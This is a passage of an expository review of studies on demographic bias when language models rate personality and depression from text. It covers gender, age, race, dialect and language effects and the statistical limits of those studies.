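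GPT-4 also exaggerated a real age difference in conscientiousness. Older users rated themselves about 0.46 standard deviations higher than younger users did, and GPT-4 rated them about 0.66 higher. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of .26 with self-report, which would predict a gap of about 0.12. Older users may have posted more about jobs and children, which GPT-4 could have taken as signs of responsibility even in users who weren't especially conscientious.

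### How many people a comparison needs

Peters and Matz found no significant difference in within-group correlations between men and women, or between younger and older users. This suggests that the models ranked people about equally well in each group, but the study was too small to confirm it.

The chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size is its statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. To compare two correlations, they first convert each correlation r to

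z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

because the random error in z is almost the same whatever the true correlation is. For 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

3 + 2 × (2.80 / difference between the two z values)².

A correlation of .30 becomes .310 and a correlation of .20 becomes .203, a difference of .107. Dividing 2.80 by .107 gives about 26. Squaring that, doubling the result and adding 3 gives nearly 1,400 people per group.

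| True correlations in the two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| .30 and 0 | 170 |
| .30 and .10 | 360 |
| .50 and .40 | 1,000 |
| .30 and .20 | 1,400 |
| .30 and .25 | 5,400 |

With 631 women and 369 men, the Facebook study had about a 37 per cent chance of detecting a difference between a correlation of .30 in one group and .20 in the other. For 80 per cent power, the second correlation would have had to be about .12. If the sample correlations had been exactly .30 for both men and women, the confidence interval for the difference would still have run from about −.12 to .12. The comparison of age groups had similarly low power.

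As a second check, Peters and Matz standardised the models' scores within each gender, which removes any gap between the averages, and found no significant change in the overall correlations. This check was no more sensitive than the first, because a gap of 0.89 standard deviations unrelated to self-report would lower a correlation of .35 only to about .32.

Differences in average scores are far easier to detect than differences in ranking. A study needs only about 63 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation. A study with 300 people per group will therefore detect most of the serious differences in average scores but miss most differences in ranking. If such a study reports that a model is biased in its average scores but not in its ranking, the reason may be the sample size rather than the model.

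The problem is worse when one group is small, because the smaller group limits the study's power. With 100 people in one group, a study has 80 per cent power to detect a fall in correlation from .30 only if it falls to about .03 or lower, however many people are in the other group. The 2024 chatbot experiment from the previous section also found few differences between groups, but it had fewer participants than the Facebook study, so the same caution applies.

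Researchers can make a null result more useful by publishing the two correlations with a confidence interval for the difference. A reader can then see whether the study ruled out a gap of .10 or merely failed to find one. Combining several studies would also help if they all publish these figures.

### Video interviews for a job

Zhang and colleagues tested for a difference in average scores among 685 people, including 447 women and 231 men, in a mock application for a management traineeship at a fictitious company. Each applicant recorded answers to eight questions, four designed to bring out extraversion and four to bring out conscientiousness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated both traits from 1 to 5, using automatic transcripts of the answers and a note of which trait each question concerned.

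The two reference measures were a questionnaire that applicants completed, with ten items per trait, and ratings of each applicant by four trained observers who watched the video. Both used HEXACO, a six-trait alternative to the Big Five that also includes extraversion and conscientiousness.

GPT-4 agreed much better with the observers than with the applicants. Its ratings accounted for 53 per cent of the variance in observer-rated extraversion, but only 18 per cent in self-reported extraversion. For conscientiousness, the figure was 11 per cent for observer ratings and below zero for self-reports. A negative figure means that giving everyone the average score would have come closer to the self-reports than GPT-4's ratings did.

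Every source of ratings rated women higher than men on both traits, and the table gives the difference in standard deviations. The last row shows a conventional model that the researchers trained on the interviews.

| Source of ratings | Extraversion | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Trained observers | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
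| Trained model | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 significantly enlarged the gender gap in extraversion compared with self-report, and that GPT-4 did not. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was fairer, because its gap was almost identical to the human observers' gap, which did differ significantly from self-report. GPT-4 more likely reproduced the difference that the observers perceived. Comparing GPT-4's ratings with the observers' can't show whether the women really came across as more outgoing in these interviews or both sets of ratings reflected the same stereotype.

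On conscientiousness, GPT-4's ratings differed between the two groups by 0.40, close to the self-reported gap of 0.42. But GPT-4 was poor at estimating how conscientious individual applicants considered themselves. An employer could therefore learn very little about an individual applicant from a model that reproduces the group difference almost exactly.

Measured in standard deviations, the trained model had the largest gender gap on conscientiousness, partly because its scores varied so little. Women led by about 0.18 points on the rating scale, slightly less than the 0.20 in the observers' ratings, but the model's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.26, compared with 0.42 for the observers. This matters when an employer picks the highest scorers. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread for men and women, a cut-off that passed 15.9 per cent of women would pass about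 8 per cent of men with GPT-4 or self-report and 5 per cent with the trained model.

Age had almost no relationship with either model's ratings (correlations between −.04 and .04), and education had only a weak one (up to .14). The researchers also had raters judge each applicant's attractiveness from a few seconds of video. Attractiveness correlated .25 with the observers' ratings of extraversion but only .12 with GPT-4's, about the same as its correlation with self-reported extraversion. Giving GPT-4 only the transcript, without the video, seems to have removed some of the observers' bias, though any cues in the words remain.

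Zhang and colleagues did not test for differences by race or compare correlations within groups. The sample would have been too small to compare correlations. With 447 women and 231 men, the power to distinguish a correlation of .30 from one of .20 would have been about 26 per cent.

GPT-4's ratings of the same person changed between interviews, which suggests that instability also limits their use in any decision about one applicant. When 145 people took the same interview again at least seven months later, GPT-4's first and second ratings correlated at .59 for extraversion and .39 for conscientiousness. Some of the change came from the model, because rating the same transcript twice at a temperature of 1 gave correlations of only .79 and .61.

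The models were also poor at choosing whom to hire. When researchers selected the applicants the models rated highest for overall interview performance, with fewer than ten places to fill, under 10 per cent of the choices matched those of professional recruiters. The models gave high scores to a large share of the applicants. Equal pass rates for men and women would not show that a model had picked the right people from either group.

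### Depression in posts by Black and White Americans

Race has received less attention than gender or age, partly because many datasets do not record it. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) examined it directly. The study trained conventional models on scored examples instead of using zero-shot ratings, so its results can't show how a current language model would perform. But the study and the letters that followed it raise most of the problems a zero-shot comparison would face.

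The researchers matched 434 Black and 434 White Facebook users in the United States on age and gender. About three quarters were women. Everyone had completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and shared their status updates, with a median of about 12,600 words per Black user and 14,300 per White user.

People used "I", "me" and "my" more often the more depressed they were, as many earlier studies had found, but only among White users. Black users said "I" more than White users overall, but their use of it was unrelated to their depression scores. Depression was also linked to more frequent use of five of the 23 groups of negative-emotion words studied, including those about worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging, but again only among White users.

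Rai and colleagues then trained separate models on each group's posts and tested each model on both groups. One version of the models used counts of words, phrases and topics, and the other used embeddings from BERT, a small language model from 2018. The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with PHQ-9 scores.

| Training posts and method | White users | Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users, word counts | .39 | .13 |
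| Black users, word counts | .20 | .13 |
| White users, BERT | .35 | .10 |
| Black users, BERT | .16 | .06 |

The gap between .39 and .13 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Training on Black users' posts did not help, so a lack of Black writers in the training data does not fully explain the gap. A correlation of .13 in 434 people is far too low to be useful for screening, but it is distinguishable from zero. Otto (2024) therefore slightly overstated the result in a news release, writing that such methods "don't appear to work" on posts by Black people.

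Rai and colleagues offered two possible explanations. Depression might not show in Black people's language, or it might show in ways the study did not examine, such as other kinds of words or tone of voice. Two letters in the same journal objected mainly to the first explanation.

In *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) pointed out that the model trained on Black users' posts did better on White users than on Black users. Models normally do best on data like their training data, and neither of the proposed explanations accounts for the reversal. Wang argued that the reversal and the missing details about the size of the training and test sets cast doubt on the results.

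The reversal is weak evidence, because the difference between .20 and .13 is well within chance for groups of 434, and so is the difference between .16 and .06 with BERT. If the reversal is real, one plausible cause is that some signs of depression are common to both groups but White users express them more strongly. A model that learned these signs from Black users' posts could then work better on White users. According to the paper's supporting information, Rai and colleagues used equal groups and five-fold cross-validation, in which a model learns from four fifths of the people and is tested on the rest. The supporting information also describes the amount of text from each group.

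Wang's other objection is that the researchers used BERT's embeddings without fine-tuning BERT on the task, which usually gives worse results. That limitation is a good reason not to conclude that Black people's posts contain no signs of depression. But it doesn't explain the gap, since the same method reached .35 for White users. A stronger model would close the gap only if it improved predictions more for Black users than for White users.

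De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, focused more on where people were writing. Facebook posts are public, and people often hide mental illness for fear of being judged. Black users may have further reason to hide it because of prejudice and discrimination, and may discuss depression more openly in private messages or therapy. This could explain a difference between the groups if Black users hold back more than White users do. Other points in the letter apply to both groups. For example, status updates offer little context, but they were similarly short in both groups, with a median of 10 words for Black users and 11 for White users.

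De Freitas also suggested that newer models might understand Black people's writing better because they were trained on a much wider range of text than the books and Wikipedia articles used to train BERT. Researchers could test this by having a current model rate the same posts without any training examples. If its correlations were similar in both groups, the old methods would be the likely problem. If the gap remained, the posts or the questionnaire would be more likely explanations, though the new model might also have the same weakness as the old ones. Other teams can't run this test with the average language-marker scores that Rai and colleagues made public.

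De Freitas noted that Black Americans differ among themselves in education, income, family structure and cultural identity. A single correlation for all Black users could hide differences in how easy it is to recognise depression in their posts.

### Comparing models is not comparing groups

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) reports results by race in a way that is easy to misread. It tested language models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini and a version of Llama 3, on screening for anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. It states that accuracy "differed significantly by race across models". For anxiety, the test statistic was 64.58 among white participants and 20.63 among non-white participants, both significant.

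These statistics come from Cochran's Q test, which compares several methods applied to the same people. Within each racial group, some models were more accurate than others, but the test doesn't show that any model was more accurate for one group than for the other. The statistic also grows with the number of people tested, so its larger value for white participants isn't evidence of a larger bias. GPT-4.1 Mini was generally the most accurate for the three specific conditions in both groups, which helps with choosing a model but doesn't establish whether the models are fair.

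Researchers can compare groups by testing whether each model's accuracy differs between white and non-white participants. But plain accuracy can mislead when a condition is more common in one group. If 20 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another have depression, a program that always answers "no" is 80 per cent accurate for the first and 60 per cent for the second. Comparing the rates of missed cases and false alarms separately avoids this problem. The label "non-white" also combines groups whose results may differ in opposite directions. Minorities don't always fare worse. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) found the highest balanced accuracy for African American participants in one set of clinical interviews.

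### One gap with three possible causes

When a model's errors differ between groups, the cause may be the model, the way people in each group write, or the way they answer the questionnaire. A subgroup comparison can't separate these causes, even if it is large and well analysed.

Suppose men and women both rate their own agreeableness at 3.5 on average, and a model gives men 3.5 and women 3.8. At least three situations would produce these results.

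| Cause | Women's actual agreeableness | Agreeableness shown in women's posts | Model's score | Women's self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is biased | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Women write more warmly than men with the same trait level | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Women underrate themselves | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

A researcher sees only the last two columns, which are the same in every row. In the first situation, the model adds 0.3 points because a text seems to be by a woman. In the second, it reads the posts correctly, but birthday wishes and thanks make their authors seem more agreeable than they are. In the third, the model's rating is right, and the error is in the questionnaire score. Real data may mix all three, and two of them can cancel each other out, so equal errors across groups don't prove that a model is unbiased.

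Peters and Matz acknowledge that they can't tell whether their results come from the models or from differences in how people express themselves online. The inflated gap in agreeableness fits both explanations. Women may have written more affectionate posts, or the models may have associated women with kindness.

Correlations are ambiguous in the same way. A lower correlation in one group may mean that the model rates its members less accurately, that they reveal less in what they write, or that their questionnaire answers contain more random error. If a questionnaire's reliability were .85 in one group and .60 in another, a model that rated both groups equally accurately could show correlations of .30 and .25. The correlation will also be lower in a group whose members differ little on the trait.

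Rai and colleagues cite two studies in which the PHQ-9 questionnaire showed measurement invariance across racial groups, meaning that people with the same underlying level of depression tend to give the same answers whatever their race. If that also holds for these Facebook users, faulty self-reports probably don't account for the gap between .39 and .13. The model and the posts remain possible causes.

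Researchers could compare the model's rating and the self-report with a third measure, such as a clinical interview or ratings by several friends, to see which is further from it. The 68 friend ratings in the Facebook study were too few to divide by gender, and friends' ratings may reflect the same stereotypes as the model's. To isolate the model's contribution, researchers can give it the same text twice and change only a sign of who wrote it, such as a name. The writing and the questionnaire answers stay the same, so neither can explain a change in the score.

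## Experiments that change only the cue to a person's identity

A counterfactual test gives a model two versions of a text that differ only in a cue to the writer's identity, such as a name. For example, a model might score an introduction by "Todd" at 3.4 for conscientiousness and the same introduction by "Tyrone" at 3.2. A single pair could differ by chance, but if the gap persists across many texts, names and runs, the names caused it.

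The test doesn't show why the names had this effect, because first names can suggest a person's age or social class as well as race. It also can't show which score is more accurate, because an invented introduction has no real author to check the scores against. Sometimes a cue carries real information. Women rate themselves as somewhat more neurotic than men on average, so a model with little other information could reduce its average error by scoring women higher. It would still be scoring two people differently on otherwise identical evidence, which many people would consider unfair even if it improved accuracy.

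### The same introduction with a different name

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations between January and March 2026. They included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, which newer models have since replaced. The models made about 4 million judgements in an experiment on names and 144,000 in one on dialect.

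For the names experiment, Törnberg wrote 211 short introductions and inserted names typical of Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans, 40 for each group. In one introduction, the person enjoys quiet moments at home and likes routine. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was self-disciplined, warm, aggressive or hireable. The paper gives the introductions' length as 80 to 200 words, but its template has only a greeting and two sentences, and its example is 13 words long. Because the introductions contain so little other evidence, a name may affect the answers more than it would in a long essay.

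The gap is the share of "yes" answers for a minority group's names minus the share for White names of the same gender. A gap of −.060 means six fewer "yes" answers per hundred. These gaps are averages over all 19 models for five of the questions.

| Is the person… | Arab names | Asian names | Black names | Hispanic names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| self-disciplined? | −.026 | −.031 | −.060 | −.028 |
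| dominant? | −.017 | −.027 | +.004 | −.026 |
| creative? | +.006 | +.026 | +.012 | +.006 |
| poor? | +.012 | +.005 | +.005 | +.022 |
| hireable? | +.076 | +.030 | +.031 | −.001 |

Most effects were small. Törnberg ran 2,964 tests, one for each combination of model, question and minority group, and 116 were significant after correcting for the number of tests. The four million judgements work out at only about 750 pairs per test, which is too few to reliably detect a gap of .01 or .02 in a single model. The other 2,848 results therefore don't show that names had no effect.

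Törnberg therefore also counted how many models' ratings differed in the same direction. Eighteen of the 19 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, and the gap was significant in seven. Eighteen also rated them as more aggressive, but the average gap was only .012 and was significant in one model.

The lower self-discipline scores for the four minority groups are not fully independent results, because each group is compared with the same 40 White names. If models happen to associate those names with discipline, all four gaps will be negative. Some of the Black women's names, such as Hattie, Mable and Bessie, may also suggest an older person. Törnberg chose names that an OpenAI language model associated most distinctively with each group, and more typical names might have smaller effects.

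Törnberg concludes that the effects follow familiar stereotypes, but only some do, such as the higher ratings of Asian-named people for intelligence (+.043) and the lower ones for confidence (−.036) and sociability (−.040). Others contradict the stereotypes. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Arab names as less angry, and all 19 rated people with Asian names as less self-disciplined, although Asian Americans are usually stereotyped as hard-working. With 39 questions and four groups, a reader who looks for stereotypes after seeing the results is likely to find some.

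### The same sentences in two dialects

Dialect had far larger effects than names. Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 frustrated or confrontational messages in Standard American English, then rewrote each in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). AAVE has its own grammatical rules, so "he be working" means that he works regularly, while "he working" means that he is working now. The rewritten texts used nine such features and kept the same content.

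The models answered 14 of the earlier questions about the introductions and judged whether the messages were toxic or angry. The table compares the effect of changing the dialect with the effect of changing a White name to a Black one.

| Judgement | Gap for Black names | Gap for AAVE | Models with an AAVE gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −.009 | −.774 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −.020 | −.688 | 19 of 19 |
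| Hireable | +.031 | −.305 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | not given | −.179 | 16 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined | −.060 | −.148 | 16 of 19 |
| Poor | +.005 | +.078 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry (messages) | not tested | +.153 | 19 of 19 |

Of the 304 dialect tests, 121 were significant, or 40 per cent, compared with 4 per cent of the name tests.

For psychological rating, the gaps in intelligence, self-discipline and anger matter more than the gap in professional tone. Many readers define a professional tone partly by standard grammar, so a model that has learned this convention will penalise AAVE almost by definition, but no such convention links grammar to anger. The same complaint is more likely to get an "angry" label when it is written in AAVE, so a researcher using these labels to study anger would mistake some of the dialect for emotion.

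The experiment can't show whether models react to AAVE in particular or to informal English in general. Several of the nine features, such as "ain't" and dropping the final "g" in "working", also occur in casual speech by White Americans. A third version of each text, in informal English without the distinctive features of AAVE, would help separate these explanations. The models also received the texts in batches of ten that usually mixed both dialects, and the contrast may have made AAVE stand out more than it would alone.

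### The reversal on hiring

In field experiments with job applications, employers have called back applicants with minority names less often. By contrast, all 19 models rated people with Arab names and people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, and 17 also rated people with Asian names higher. The gap between Arab and White names was the largest average effect in the names experiment and was significant in 12 models.

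Törnberg suggests that developers trained their models not to discriminate by name in hiring, a well-known and easily checked form of bias, and that this training overcorrected. The large penalty for AAVE on the same question fits this explanation, because auditors are less likely to test for dialect.

But overcorrection is only an inference, since Törnberg did not examine how developers trained the models or compare versions of a model from before and after that training. Applicants with Hispanic names gained no advantage, although a general correction in favour of minority applicants should have helped them too. The introductions were also written to avoid words about education and leadership, so the models had almost no evidence about anyone's suitability for a job, and the reversal might disappear with real CVs.

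An employer who tested a model only by swapping names on hiring questions would conclude that the model slightly favours minority applicants, and would miss the much larger penalty for applicants who write in AAVE.

### How far the results extend

Yes-or-no answers make the size of these effects hard to interpret. Törnberg told the models to answer "yes" if a statement was more likely than not to be true. If a model's estimate of the probability that a text sounds professional falls from 60 to 40 per cent for every text, its share of "yes" answers falls from 100 per cent to zero, whereas a larger fall, from 95 to 60 per cent, changes no answers. Llama 4 Maverick rated 94 per cent of the standard texts and none of the AAVE versions as professional in tone, which could reflect either a huge shift in its estimates or a moderate one around the cut-off. The gaps therefore can't be converted into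 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

Agreement among the 19 models is also weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent. Eight came from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic, and all 19 were trained on overlapping collections of text. They all judged the same introductions, so an oddity in one of the 15 dialect pairs would affect every model's results, and running each model 50 times would not fix this because it adds no new texts.

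Törnberg did not have people rate the same texts. Human readers might penalise AAVE more or less than the models do, so the results can't show whether replacing human readers with a model would increase bias. The names and dialect are also specific to the United States.

### Patients with eating disorders

Changing a patient's gender had a small effect on GPT-4's ratings of clinical cases. In *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025) took 30 published descriptions of patients with anorexia or bulimia. They wrote four versions of each, varying the gender of the patient and of the partner the patient lived with. In late 2023, they had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, act as a clinical psychologist and fill in two questionnaires three times for each version.

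On the questionnaire for mental quality of life, which runs from 0 to 100 with higher scores meaning better health, men averaged 12.8 and women 15.1. Schnepper and colleagues call this a bias because they know of no evidence that men with these disorders are worse off. The partner's gender had no significant effect. On the questionnaire for the severity of the eating disorder, neither cue had a significant effect, but the scores averaged about 5.6 out of 6, which left little room for a difference to appear.

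The evidence for the gender effect is weak. The researchers tested six effects, and one was significant, with a p-value of .04. If none of the effects were real, six independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low more than a fifth of the time. The significant estimate was a gender gap of 3.25 points among patients with an opposite-sex partner. Among patients with a same-sex partner, the gap was about 1.2 points.

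GPT-4's general error was much larger than the gender gap. Its quality-of-life scores were around 20 points below the averages for real patient groups, and it overestimated the severity of the eating disorders by about 1.6 points. Even with the gender gap removed, its scores would still make patients look much more ill than they are.

Researchers have rarely studied sexual orientation in these experiments, and have studied race in psychiatric cases only slightly more often. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Bouguettaya and colleagues in which four models were given psychiatric cases that stated the patient's race, implied it or left it out. The diagnoses stayed mostly the same, but the recommended treatment often changed when the patient was African American. A test that compares only symptom scores could miss this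 kind of bias.

### ADHD symptoms and gender

In an experiment on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), GPT-4o's apparent gender bias reversed when the cue changed from a label to a name. In *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) gave the model sentences describing symptoms and asked it to match each with "women", "men" or "basketball", a meaningless option included to check whether the model was following the task. A second version replaced "women" and "men" with a woman's and a man's first name.

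For symptoms of inattention, GPT-4o picked "women" 80 per cent of the time when it chose a gender word, but a woman's name 38 per cent of the time when it chose a name. For sentences that combined inattention with hyperactivity, the figures were 93 and 61 per cent. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that explicit gender words may lead the model to overcorrect because of its training against bias. Nobody has tested this explanation or the one for Törnberg's hiring result.

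The order of the options is a simpler possible explanation. "Women" always came before "men", while the man's name always came before the woman's. A model that tended to choose the first option would produce a reversal like the one for inattention. Order can't explain everything, because GPT-4o mostly chose the woman's name for the combined symptoms even though it came second. Repeating the experiment with the order reversed would show how much order matters.

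The task also differs from rating a person. GPT-4o had to pick a gender for every symptom, even for symptoms it didn't associate with either, so a strong skew in its choices might have no effect on how severely it rates a woman's or a man's symptoms. Researchers could test this by adding the writer's gender to a full account of the symptoms and asking for a severity score.

### Telling a model the writer's gender

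An early experiment stated the gender of real writers, though only to the now outdated GPT-3.5. In *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked the model to label Twitter users as high or low on each Big Five trait, then repeated the request with a note that the person was a woman or a man.

| Rated high in openness | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
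| Self-report | 51.0% | 52.4% | −1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 without the note | 74.8% | 70.1% | +4.7 |
| GPT-3.5 with the note | 82.3% | 68.0% | +14.3 |

The note tripled a gap between women and men that didn't exist in the self-reports. The share of women rated high rose and the share of men fell, so the change can't be due only to the presence of an extra sentence. The note also made GPT-3.5 more likely to rate women as conscientious and agreeable. Average accuracy across the five traits didn't improve, going from 55.5 to 55.2 per cent. Stating the writer's age instead lowered it to 54.0 per cent.

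However, the labels may have changed for only a few people. The paper lists 174 women and 174 men in a dataset of 294 users, which can't be right. Its percentages are consistent with 147 of each. If those are the correct counts, the rise for women is a net change of 11 people, and the fall for men is a net change of three.

In a more recent experiment, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, told six models that they had decided to hire a candidate, gave them the candidate's sex but none of the candidate's writing, and asked for answers to a 100-item personality questionnaire. The models answered 400 times for each sex in each of four languages. The largest differences were in emotionality, a trait that covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The table shows how much higher the models rated women than men, in standard deviations.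 The first row gives the difference between women's and men's self-reports in the United States, South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong.

| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human self-reports | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
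| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Claude's gender difference in Korean was five times the one in Korean self-reports. DeepSeek, Syn-Pro and HyperCLOVA X, which were developed mainly for East Asian languages, usually showed much smaller differences than people did. A model's gender stereotype can therefore depend on the language of the prompt as well as the developer.

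The comparison with people is imperfect because the standard deviation for people reflects how much real individuals differ, while the one for models reflects how much the answers varied over 400 runs about the same undescribed candidate. A gap of 0.4 points is 0.8 standard deviations if that variation is 0.5 points, but 2 if it is 0.2 points. For the same gap, a model that answers more consistently will therefore appear more biased. Choi and colleagues caution that the two measurements are not equivalent, but report that the general pattern held when they calculated the differences in other ways. A better human baseline would come from asking people to fill in the same questionnaire about a stranger, knowing only the stranger's sex.

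### Depression ratings in English and Chinese

Researchers can also vary the language of a text, another cue to identity, while trying to keep the content the same. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* compared ratings of roughly 1,000 social-media posts in English and in Chinese translation. GPT-4o and Qwen3 classified the depression in each post as minimal, mild, moderate or severe, and the researchers took the most common answer from 30 runs.

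Both models underestimated severity more often in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o underestimated 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English, compared with 46 and 17 for Qwen3. The downward shift was largest for posts with moderate or severe depression, where an underestimate could do the most harm. But the average shift was small, at 0.08 of a severity level for GPT-4o and 0.04 for Qwen3.

The researchers suggest that Chinese prompts may bring in attitudes to mental illness from Chinese-language training texts. In support, they found that in Chinese both models generally expressed more stigma on questionnaires and were worse at recognising stigmatising remarks. But the instruction and the post changed language together, so either could have caused the shift. The translation software might also have softened the posts. With a second translation program, Qwen3's results were similar, but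 GPT-4o's difference shrank to 24 posts against 15.

The two instructions also defined the categories differently. In English, "severe" included clear suicidal thoughts. The Chinese definition required suicidal intent, a plan or recent self-harm, and placed mild suicidal thoughts without a plan under "moderate". The Chinese definition of "mild" also covered people who could only partly keep up their daily activities, while the English one allowed only a mild effect on those activities. Both differences would push ratings down in Chinese, even in a model with no cultural bias. Matching the definitions and then testing each post with both instructions would separate these explanations.

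Another experiment also casts doubt on a purely cultural explanation. Clinical studies have found that people with depression in East Asia tend to report more bodily symptoms, such as tiredness, than those in Western countries. Sakai and colleagues asked models which symptoms a depressed person from a given country would have. Switching from English to Japanese, Chinese or Hindi brought the answers closer to this clinical pattern in only 15 of 30 conditions. For GPT-4o, it moved them further away in every condition.

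### Different cues to the same identity

Which group a model appears to favour can depend on the cue used. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts to test GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B. The models gave advice on whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for and whether an employer or landlord was breaking the law. They didn't rate anyone's personality or mental health, but the method is the same as in the experiments above.

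The researchers signalled race by giving the user's name, stating the user's race, adding an earlier conversation by a real person of that race, or rewriting the question in AAVE. They used the first three kinds of cue for gender as well. Different cues led to opposite conclusions about which group got the higher salary or more "yes" answers in eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice for race, and in eight of the nine for gender.

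A researcher who used only one cue would have found a racial difference in the opposite direction from the majority of cues 32 per cent of the time, and a gender difference in the opposite direction 23 per cent of the time. With so many prompts, even trivial differences can be statistically clear, so some of these reversals may be between cues that slightly favour different groups. Names and earlier conversations usually produced almost no racial difference.

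Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race. The table shows how often two of the models identified users as Black when the cue was meant to signal that they were Black.

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Name | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% |
| AAVE | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

These figures suggest that the small effects of names in Törnberg's experiment may partly reflect how seldom models connect a name with a race, rather than an absence of racial stereotypes. AAVE was about as weak a signal of race, yet it had by far the largest effects in that experiment. Models may therefore penalise the grammar itself without inferring the writer's race. OLMo2's results support this idea, because it never identified an AAVE user as Black but showed the largest dialect differences in advice of the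 three models. This evidence is indirect, since a model's guess about a user's race may not reflect what influences its other answers.

People who write in AAVE face the same penalty whether the model is responding to their grammar or to their perceived race, but how to remove the penalty depends on the cause. If the model is responding to grammar, hiding names or telling it to ignore race would do little.

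### Constructed tests and real writers

Tests on constructed texts and comparisons of real writers agree most on gender. When Ji and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that a Twitter user was a woman, it became more likely to rate her as open, conscientious and agreeable. On Facebook posts, models from the same family also rated women higher than men on these three traits, by more than the self-reports justified. At least part of the Facebook gap could therefore come from the models' assumptions about women rather than from how women write. Those assumptions alone don't explain why the errors on the Facebook data were larger for men.

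The designs seem to give conflicting results on anxiety and worry. Claude and GPT-5.2 rated women as far more emotional than men when given only a person's sex, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no significant gender gap in neuroticism when rating Facebook posts. These were different models, and emotionality, unlike neuroticism, includes sentimentality and dependence. A stereotype may also have less influence when a model is given 200 status updates. If so, tests with little or no text will exaggerate the bias that real writers face.

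Evidence from real conversations supports this explanation, although again only for advice. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) placed questions about salary, health and other matters after real users' conversations with a chatbot. Where the recommended salary differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations differed by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. Groups differ somewhat in what they talk about, so a model can treat them differently on average without recognising which group a user belongs to.

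For race, the two designs mostly measure different things. A counterfactual test measures how far a cue moves the score, so a model can pass it and still be less accurate for some groups. In the study of Black and White Facebook users, trained models predicted depression much less accurately for Black users. A counterfactual test wouldn't detect a problem like this. A model's scores could stay the same whatever the name or dialect and still be less accurate for Black users, if the model didn't pick up the ways many of them express depression.

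A comparison of real writers by race can also hide a large dialect penalty. Suppose one in five texts by Black writers is in AAVE, and the probability that a model calls the writer intelligent is .18 lower for those texts than for all others. The average gap between Black and White writers is then only .036, which a study with a few hundred people would probably miss. Comparing real writers by dialect as well as by race would reveal the penalty.

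Researchers could combine both designs by adding cues to real texts whose writers have completed a personality questionnaire. Adding a cue leaves the text intact, unlike the masking of content words described earlier. A current model could score the same Facebook posts three times, once with no gender stated, once with every writer described as a woman and once with every writer described as a man. The difference between the last two sets of scores would show how much of the gender gap in agreeableness a cue alone can produce. Comparing the scores with the questionnaire results would show which set was closer for the women and which for the men.

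## Correcting the scores and testing the correction

A researcher who finds that a model's scores are biased can change the instruction, correct the averages and regressions calculated from the scores, or adjust the scores themselves. Averaging the scores of several models removes only the errors they don't share, and fine-tuning requires scored examples. The easiest remedy to try is telling the model to be fair.

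### Telling the model to be fair

In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) had GPT-4o mini read clinical interviews and decide whether each person had depression, then compared its answers with results from an eight-item version of the PHQ. Each prompt included one, three or five example interviews with the correct answers, so the method was not strictly zero-shot.

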